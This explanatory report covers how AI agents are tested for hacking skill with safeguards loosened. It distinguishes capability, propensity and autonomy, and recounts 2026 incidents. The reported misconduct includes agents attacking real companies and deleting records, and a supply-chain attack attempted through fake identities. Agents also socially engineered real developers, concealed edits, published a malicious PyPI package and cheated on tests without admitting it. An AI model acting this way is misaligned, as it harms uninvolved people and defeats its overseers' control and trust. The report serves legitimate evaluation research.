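# How to interpret tests in which AI systems take unauthorised actions under loosened constraints

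## How AI agents are tested with their constraints loosened

On 29 July 2026 the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a hacking exercise. The model was meant to attack a fictional target in a simulated network, but the target shared its name with a real web address, and a configuration mistake had given the model access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, exploited a basic weakness in it and then used credentials it had found to operate the site.

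These exercises are cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well an AI model can hack. Developers, governments and specialist firms run them, mostly before a model is released to the public. Evaluators often loosen some of the model's usual constraints first, for example by switching off the filters that block harmful requests, connecting the model to the internet, or letting it work for a day without interruption. In several such tests in 2026, models acted against people and organisations that were not involved in the testing.

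### One run, from prompt to score

A language model produces text, and it can act only when other software carries out what it writes. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Engineers call the software that connects the model to its tools a harness or scaffold. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together, so either can cause a poor score.

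A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. In a task like those in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the run opens with a prompt in which the agent plays an employee of a made-up company and must break into another machine on the network and bring back a piece of secret text by any method it likes. The model writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then a tool call, such as a command that lists the machines nearby. The harness executes the command and returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer, gives up or exhausts its budget, which ends the run. According to Anthropic's September 2026 reassessment, the runs in which its Claude models broke into real systems each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

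A grader, often a short program, then checks the actual outcome rather than the agent's account of it. For example, an agent that says it has booked a flight passes only if the reservation exists in the database. The prompt, the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs together make up the transcript. In a hacking task, the grader may need only the final answer, but anyone who wants to know how the agent got it has to read the rest of the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reads transcripts alongside pass rates partly because, as it has warned, a bug in a task can make a capable agent look weak.

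Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. In a joint exercise by government institutes, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave two models repeated attempts at 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how repeated runs are counted. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance of at least one success matters more for misuse, because an attacker can keep trying.

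### Sandboxes, flags and ranges

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the effects of an agent's tool calls from reaching anything else. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A sandbox can block access to some systems and allow access to others. AISI's virtual machines kept agents away from AISI's own systems, but in the July 2026 test that led to attacks on real people and organisations, the machines had a working internet connection. An agent with that access can do harm outside the sandbox without breaking out of it.

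A safer design uses synthetic tools, which imitate an action such as a payment without performing it. Seah and colleagues wrote such tools for the half of the joint exercise that dealt with fraud and leaked data, accepting some loss of realism. Hacking tests are harder to fake, because an agent looking for an unexpected route into a machine needs a machine that it can actually break into.

Most of these tests take one of two forms. The first is the capture-the-flag task, a format borrowed from human hacking contests, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a practice target. These tasks are easy to grade and range from trivial to expert level. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a public set of 40 such tasks.

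A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for hacking exercises, with many machines and a chain of weaknesses between them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network from which the agent must steal data held in a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which the evaluators group into nine milestones so that an agent that gets halfway earns partial credit. In the runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws on, each agent could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI acknowledges that ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. This makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, so a full score does not show that the agent could get through one.

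### Why evaluators switch protections off

Commercial AI models usually come with safeguards, which are filters and monitors around the model that block harmful requests or actions. Those aimed at hacking are called cyber classifiers. Safeguards are separate from safety training, which teaches the model itself to avoid causing harm. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, "safeguards off" meant that the models ran without the company's classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training.

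If an evaluator leaves the classifier on and the agent fails to complete an attack, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or the classifier stopped it. Developers need to know what the model can do to decide how strong the classifier should be, which is why Anthropic removes safeguards before measuring. Knowing this matters even more for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because a user who runs one privately can leave out the developer's classifiers. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one such model shortly before the planned release of its files and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

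The argument for giving agents internet access is that a skilled human attacker would use it to look things up, download tools and rent servers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that without controlled access, some threat scenarios become less realistic and the test no longer measures what a misuser could do with the model. There is some evidence that tests without internet access understate what agents can do. When Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the transcripts of one set of tasks, it flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost every one of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. It usually flagged missing programs alongside these attempts, which suggests that the agents were trying to download something and could not. This evidence is only suggestive, because "hard" meant that agents passed less than half the time, and an agent that is stuck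 for other reasons will also try more things, including the internet.

Irregular concedes that internet access may let a model go beyond its containment, and Anthropic writes that testing without safeguards is safe only when the test is properly contained. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved, and said it would now require evaluators to justify internet access each time.

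### The conditions that can change

Public accounts mention filters and network access most often, but a test has other settings, and each can change what an agent does.

| Condition | What varies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Which filters and blocking monitors stay on |
| Network access | Whether the sandbox connects to the internet, and to which parts of it |
| Credentials | Which accounts, passwords and keys the agent starts with or can find |
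| Stated scope | Which systems, accounts and methods the prompt allows or forbids, if it names any |
| Time and compute budget | How many hours, tokens and attempts the agent gets |
| Monitoring | Who or what watches the run, and whether anything can stop it midway |
| Solvability | Whether the intended route to the answer works |

Test settings can be accidental. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents, where a misconfiguration had allowed internet access, with AISI's, where the evaluators had allowed it deliberately. In some of AISI's July runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the intended limits.

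Even when a task contains no mistake, evaluators may not know whether it can be solved. Anthropic advises people who build ordinary agent tests that a task with no success across many runs is most often broken. That rule is hard to apply to tasks at the limit of what models can do. ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that OpenAI was using in July 2026, contained 198 that none of the company's models had solved. OpenAI says that some tasks may have no known solution, so any of those 198 could be either very difficult or impossible.

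The effect of the compute budget seems to depend on the model. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, even for a model that hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. But that joint exercise dates from 2025. By mid-2026, AISI was reporting that higher limits changed both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress, probably because newer models can use extra tokens to make further progress on a task. Failed runs in the joint exercise averaged 133 messages in the baseline condition, against 28 for successful ones, so most of the additional time under a higher limit goes to agents that are stuck. Irregular noticed that the stray attacks in its environment usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run.

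Monitoring is difficult because the authorised behaviour in a hacking test already looks criminal. The firm Irregular reports that most existing detection tools flag authorised attacks along with unauthorised ones, which occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. In one of its scenarios, the agent plays an accomplice to a malicious employee and must find and use private keys. The command for using an exposed key as the test intends may look almost identical in the transcript to one that breaks into a stranger's website.

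### What an agent can reach and what it may touch

A landlord gives a plumber a master key to do a repair in flat 3. The key opens every door in the building, but the job is only in that one flat. Having a key that opens flat 5 would not excuse the plumber for going through the drawers there.

An agent's permissions are what the set-up technically lets it do, such as reach the internet. Its scope is the systems, accounts and methods that the evaluators allow it to use in a task, whether they state this or only intend it. An action is unauthorised if it falls outside what the people running the agent had allowed, however easy the set-up made it.

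Much of the trouble in 2026 arose because evaluators did not state all the limits they intended. AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rule about what the agents could do online. AISI had thought that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, would not need such a rule.

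Irregular says that the instructions for the evaluation with the unlucky company name included the internal addresses where the agent should find its target. Anthropic says that the prompt did not constrain where the model could search. Both can be true, because giving an agent an address to start from does not forbid it from searching elsewhere.

In the version of the analogy that fits the opening case, the landlord has also told the plumber that the building is an empty film set. Going into flat 5 is still unauthorised, but it is much weaker evidence of bad character, at least until the plumber notices a sign that someone may be living there, such as a warm kettle.

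### Who runs the tests

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and buy or borrow further tests from outside. Government institutes also test models. AISI, as a trusted partner, can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers for its own evaluations, and it took part in the joint exercise with institutes and public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. Irregular, a commercial firm, builds simulated environments and runs models through them, typically thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, also investigates after something goes wrong. It examined OpenAI's July incident with Redwood Research, another outside group, and has an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff.

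Testing is often hurried. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios) that outside evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days. The work is also divided between organisations. In the Anthropic incidents, the company's prompt ruled out internet access but the environment its partner had built allowed it, and neither side knew this until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts.

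A record of an agent breaking into a stranger's website may reflect what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its prompt led it to assume, or a security gap that someone left in a network. Informed readers can disagree about which explanation is right, and can change their minds. In July 2026 Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September, after further experiments on the same transcripts, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation.

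## Capability, propensity and autonomy are three different measurements

When an agent breaks into a stranger's website, its developer may want to know whether the agent could do the same to a well-defended target (capability), how often it would try (propensity), and whether anyone suggested it (autonomy). A single incident bears on all three, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

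### Capability is the best performance anyone has found

A model's capability is what it can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical version of this idea, in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion). Evaluators see only performance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a test score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement, and that the inference rests on assumptions evaluators often leave unstated.

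An agent that retrieves the flag by the intended route can do the task, but an agent that fails does not necessarily lack the ability. It may have had a confusing prompt, a missing program or too little time, or it may have refused. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to remove such obstacles, and they can never be sure that they have removed them all. A failed test therefore gives only a lower bound on capability, because the model may be able to do more than it has shown.

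A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so testers who rely on a low score can badly underestimate it. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), researchers trained a model to hide its abilities during tests for dangerous capabilities, and its performance there fell to 36.1% of its normal level. After they gave it further training that discourages sandbagging, its performance recovered to 95.6%.

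A small compute budget is a common reason that tests underestimate capability. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. It plots the success rate against the tokens used, which shows what the score would have been at any smaller budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

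The token budget strongly affects a popular measure of capability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes with a given probability (AISI uses 80%). For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the preceding year. A small fixed budget therefore underestimates capability by more with each generation of models.

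If the success rate stops rising as the budget grows, evaluators have some reason to think they are near the agent's limit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit and seeing what happens. But the success rate can also level off because the evaluators capped the number of turns or because the agent handles long transcripts badly. The AISI researchers chose simple, general methods to bring out performance, so even their highest figures are lower bounds.

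The right token budget depends on whose behaviour the test is meant to predict. Results at 50 million tokens help predict what a well-funded attacker could do, but small budgets are a better guide for someone with little money.

### Propensity has no value until someone states the conditions

How often does a particular driver break the speed limit? Nobody can give a number without knowing which road the driver is on, whether there are cameras and whether the driver is late for something. The propensity of an AI agent has the same dependence on circumstances. It is the probability that the agent takes a certain action, given a model, a prompt, a set of permissions and the surroundings in which it works:

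propensity = P(action | model, prompt, permissions, surroundings)

The vertical bar means "given". Changing any condition to the right of it can change the probability, so "this model attacks real systems 5% of the time" is incomplete without those conditions, even if the figure comes from many runs.

Some researchers look for something more stable, a trait that a model carries from one task to another. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a branch of statistics that relates people's answers on a test to their underlying ability. In its usual form, the chance that someone with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

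P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a model that likes the colour red must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will make it do so. The same trait produces different error rates in the two cases, so even someone who believes in stable traits has to describe the task before predicting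 what the model will do.

There is some evidence that such traits exist. Propensities that the researchers estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and combining propensities with capabilities predicted success better than either did alone. This is encouraging for generalising from tests, but the traits were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, which are all very different from breaking into a server. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits. It also describes using system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, to move a model up and down each scale, so a measured trait belongs to the model and its instructions together.

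### Two meanings of autonomy

In one sense, autonomy is how long an agent can work without help. AISI uses the word this way when it reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete autonomously has been doubling every few months. This kind of autonomy is a capability, and the time horizon measures it.

In the other sense, autonomy means that the agent chose a particular step without anyone telling it to. AISI used this sense when it wrote that agents in its July 2026 test had taken "autonomous, unsanctioned action". An agent that worked for 30 hours and stayed within its scope throughout would be highly autonomous only in the first sense, while one that logged in to a stranger's account with its third command would be autonomous only in the second.

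The second kind comes in degrees. An operator might order an action, invite it by allowing "any method", say nothing about it, or forbid it. In AISI's test, nobody told the agent to deceive people or told it not to. Deceiving people under those conditions is more autonomous than following an order to deceive, but less flagrant than breaking an explicit rule against it.

### How the EU's Code of Practice divides them

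The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses similar categories. Independent experts drafted the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers the most advanced models, and its lead drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

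An appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, sorts possible sources of large-scale risk into three groups. The 14 capabilities include hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight. The 10 propensities include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests. The third group has 13 affordances and other features of the context, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and weaknesses in the systems around the model. Affordances correspond roughly to permissions and surroundings in the definition of propensity above.

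The chapter lists autonomy twice, once as a capability (the ability to operate autonomously) and once as an affordance (the degree of autonomy that people allow the model). An agent's choice to take an unauthorised step belongs more naturally among the propensities, since it fits neither entry. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the chapter classes unreliable performance as a propensity, although most evaluators would call an agent that succeeds only occasionally less capable.

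Signatories commit to eliciting propensities as well as capabilities. In the glossary, the European Commission (2025) describes elicitation as work that enhances either one, so that evaluators can measure the full range a model is likely to attain. Evaluators testing a capability are looking for the top of that range, but for a propensity the top is a worst case, the rate of the action under whatever conditions most encourage it. The worst case helps in deciding how strong a sandbox should be, but it doesn't show customers what to expect in ordinary use. The chapter partly deals with this by having signatories also match the tools and software of the model's expected use.

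All of this takes time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### The chance of harm is a product

For an unauthorised action to cause harm, the agent must have an opportunity, it must make an attempt, and the attempt must succeed. The chance of harm in a run is therefore

P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt given opportunity) × P(success given attempt)

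An opportunity exists if the agent can reach something it could harm. In a fully sealed sandbox, the chance of an opportunity to harm outside targets is zero, whatever the model is like. The model's propensity is the chance that it makes an attempt under the given conditions. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the model's capability and the target's defences.

Anthropic's 2024 sabotage tests show how evaluators can study a model's success at sabotage separately from its tendency to attempt it. In one test, researchers assigned a model to sneak bugs past a second model that reviewed its code, so they could measure success without waiting for a model to misbehave unprompted. The first model succeeded about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger reviewer. Neither figure measures how often a model would attempt sabotage without the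 assignment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a similar division into means, motive and opportunity, but defines opportunity as whether a harmful attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place. In the formula above, that belongs mostly to the chance of success.

In an invented example, two models each have an opportunity to take an unauthorised action in every run. Model A makes an attempt in 20% of runs, and 5% of its attempts succeed. Model B makes an attempt in 2% of runs, but 50% of its attempts succeed.

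| | Opportunity | Attempt | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Model B | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1% |

Both models cause harm in 1% of runs, but they need different remedies. Model A often attempts harmful actions but usually fails. Its developer can easily see the problem, work on it through training or clearer instructions, and check whether the rate of attempts has fallen. However, the model may become more skilled before its behaviour improves. If its success rate rose to model B's 50% and it kept making as many attempts, it would cause harm in 10% of runs.

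Model B is already skilled, so the main danger is a change of conditions that makes it attempt more often. At model A's attempt rate, it too would cause harm in 10% of runs. Its operators should limit what it can reach and have a monitor that can stop an attempt midway, because half of the attempts that get through will succeed. They may also fail to notice the problem. In 20 independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one attempt is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, for model A, and 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, for model B, so a test of that length would probably record no attempts by the more skilful model.

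The formula is simplified in that it counts at most one attempt per run and gives a defaced web page the same weight as a stolen database. The factors can also change together, because a model that becomes better at hacking may find opportunities that a weaker one would have missed.

### Which factor each condition changes

The settings that evaluators alter do not all act on the same factor, and several act on more than one.

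| Altered condition | Main effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers off | Success: nothing blocks a harmful step | Attempts that a filter would have cut short become visible |
| Internet access on | Opportunity: real targets come within reach | Success: the agent can download tools |
| Extra credentials available | Opportunity: more accounts and systems open up | Success: the agent may not need to break in |
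| Scope left vague | Attempt: no rule discourages the step | Evaluators may disagree about what was unauthorised |
| Larger compute budget | Success: more time to find a way through | Attempt: a stuck agent has longer to try other routes |
| No live monitoring | Success: nobody stops the run | Attempt, if the agent knows that nobody is watching |
| Intended route broken | Attempt: only unintended routes remain | The run says little about whether the agent could do the real task |

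These effects follow from what each setting does, but only experiments can show how large they are. The table helps assess a common objection to reports of unauthorised actions, that the safeguards were off. Classifiers sit outside the model, so switching them off mainly changes whether an attempt succeeds. Their absence is a good reason to doubt that the same attack would work through a public product, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model would try.

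Network access is different. The misconfiguration behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed created an opportunity that should not have existed.

### One run can bear on all three and measure none

In the most serious case from AISI's July test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval. The run is evidence of capability because the agent planned and kept up a complicated deception. But a human reviewer refused the code, and one refusal is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed against other reviewers. The run is also evidence of propensity because the agent made the attempt, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would do so. Finally, the run is evidence of autonomy because nobody suggested the deception, but the task pushed the agent to find some way through, so it is hard to say how much of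 the choice was the agent's own.

AISI was running a capability test, so even thousands of runs, rather than one, would give a poor estimate of how the agents behave in ordinary use. The evaluators want to know whether the agent can get the flag at all, so they give it a large budget and let it keep trying new routes after others fail. An agent that stopped at the first barrier would score badly. The tasks are also unusual. Few customers ask an agent to break into a network, and even fewer let it try for a day with the filters off.

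Task difficulty also distorts the result. An agent may stay within the rules on a hard task only because it couldn't find a way to break them, which makes it look better behaved than it is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing propensity tests for mixing capability and propensity in this way. They wrote easy questions for their own experiments so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's propensity rather than a lack of ability. Hacking tests use hard tasks instead, because a test that every model passes can no longer show which is more capable.

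The best reply to these objections is that an unprompted action is still evidence that the tendency exists. If an agent deceives a stranger even once without being told to, the probability of that action in those conditions is above zero, whatever the flaws in the test's design. AISI argues roughly this. It cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but says the behaviour was possible, sustained and new. It adds that in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so an apparently impossible task cannot be the whole explanation.

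This reply is correct, and it is enough for someone designing a sandbox, who only needs to know that an agent might try to reach beyond its task. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its email also needs to know whether this would happen one time in ten or one time in ten million in its own office.

Purpose-built tests may not be the best way to measure propensity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) put little weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour when assessing the AI agents that companies use internally. It drew instead on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in METR's own tasks, and concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. This evidence is more realistic, but it depends on what people happened to notice and report.

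### Unauthorised shortcuts also distort capability scores

Capability tests are a poor measure of propensity. Propensity can also distort their results, because an agent that breaks the rules can appear more capable than it is.

On 21 July 2026, a week before it discovered the attacks on real people, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its hacking tests. The study defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope, or one that its rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The label does not imply an intention to deceive. The agents worked on capture-the-flag tasks, and no prompt told them to cheat. A language model read each transcript and marked any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked how many human-identified examples it missed.

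All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the testing software for the answer. In one run, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

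These rates are propensities in the strict sense, measured under stated conditions. They allow a comparison between models that faced the same kind of test, but they do not show how often those models would cheat when writing a spreadsheet. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model, enough that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

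AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training has a large influence. Five models from two developers are too few to settle this. A more capable model also solves more tasks honestly and needs shortcuts less often, so it could be more likely to cheat when stuck and still have a similar overall rate of cheating.

If an agent cheats on a capability test and nobody notices, a failure is counted as a success. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Asking the agents whether they cheated would not be an adequate substitute, because they did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

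METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. When METR tested the model on software tasks in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests and used prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated time horizon, at a 50% success rate, was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

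Neither way of counting measures the model's true capability. A stolen answer does not show whether the model could have solved the task, because an agent that takes a shortcut never finishes the honest attempt. Counting cheating as failure is the more cautious way to avoid crediting a model with skills it lacks, but it can understate what the model could do. METR also tried discarding the runs with cheating, but this left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

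## Three ways in which tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents under test reached real systems in three ways. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In tests that the firm Irregular built, models from four developers found a connection that should have been closed. At OpenAI, agents broke out of an environment that engineers had isolated from the internet.

How a test reached a real system limits what the incident can show. If evaluators supplied the connection, a break-in is no evidence that the agent could have got past a working barrier. If they also told the agent that no connection existed, it had a reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise, so the break-in is weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack an outsider. If the agent defeated a barrier to reach the system, it needed both skill and a willingness to cross the boundary.

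This section sorts incidents by how the test reached real systems rather than by what the agent believed, because the route is easier to establish. Engineers can inspect a network's connections, but they have to infer beliefs from what the model wrote and did.

### AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose

On 25 July AISI began testing seven models on two cyber ranges, one new and one that it already used, to compare the ranges. It carried out 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agent played a cybersecurity expert who had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had no monitor designed to watch these runs live, and relied on the general security monitoring of its systems.

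Most runs went as planned, but in ten runs AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 during one long sequence of activity.

That agent was behind the attempt to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. This was a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install or run. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used its fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

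The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. AISI had never before seen an agent use social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) against real people.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers unconnected to the task for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records. A rule against deceiving people would not have corrected this, because misidentifying a target is a different fault from deception.

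Agents in separate runs also helped each other. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found an access token that another lab's agent had left in public and used it to look for a way into the range. It also tried to get around account limits and registered accounts with outside network services. In its other unauthorised action, it put a server carrying attack code for the range on the public internet, though the set-up did not work. The ten runs are not ten independent decisions to act without authorisation, because an agent that finds a ready-made account is in a different position from one that has to create its own.

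The behaviour is harder to interpret because there was no rule on internet use and because faulty prompts made some tasks look unsolvable within their scope. An agent that thinks it can't solve its task within scope has to give up or break a limit, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods.

The most useful evidence about propensity therefore comes from the runs in which the agent took unauthorised actions even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The missing rule might still explain some of what the agent did in those runs. An agent could reasonably take internet access as permission to download tools, read documentation and perhaps open an account, but it is much harder to read it as permission to invent several people and have them lobby a stranger.

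On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent was using to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The most serious attacks failed because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, who suspected it was malicious, opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

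No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because agents with an open internet connection had little need to break out.

### A connection that Anthropic thought was closed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

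All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, with Anthropic's cyber classifiers off. In each, Anthropic told the model, wrongly, that it had no internet access, and did not say which systems were in scope.

The set-up partly excuses the models' mistakes. Anthropic points out that evaluators deliberately fill these environments with realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is not clear evidence that it is real. But the four models saw different evidence and responded to it differently.

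Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It used basic techniques to obtain credentials, got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. In all four runs the model recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but carried on, apparently assuming the company was part of the exercise.

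The prompt made that assumption easier, because Anthropic had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. But once the model concluded that the company was real, it had evidence that its instructions were wrong, since they had ruled out internet access. That gave it good reason to question whether the company had agreed to be attacked, but Anthropic found that it almost never did.

Mythos 5 got online slightly differently, because it had to take a step of its own. Early in its run, it found credentials inside the exercise and used them to reach the real internet. The case still belongs with the mistakes, because using credentials found along the way is normal in a hacking task and the agent did not have to defeat a barrier.

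The agent then decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It expected the fictional company's systems to install the package and expose the credentials it needed. Anthropic is unsure whether the task's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. If so, the agent's plan suited the exercise, and the serious error was carrying it out on a repository that real people use.

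Publishing the package took most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The agent needed an account, which required an email address, and most email providers asked for a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found a provider that did not require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by this point that the exercise had extended into the real world.

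Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that routinely scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that vendor's live database. The agent had not known of the vendor when it published the package, so the initial harm was indiscriminate, but using the credentials was a separate choice. Removing the package did not stop the agent, which was preparing another when its session reached its time limit.

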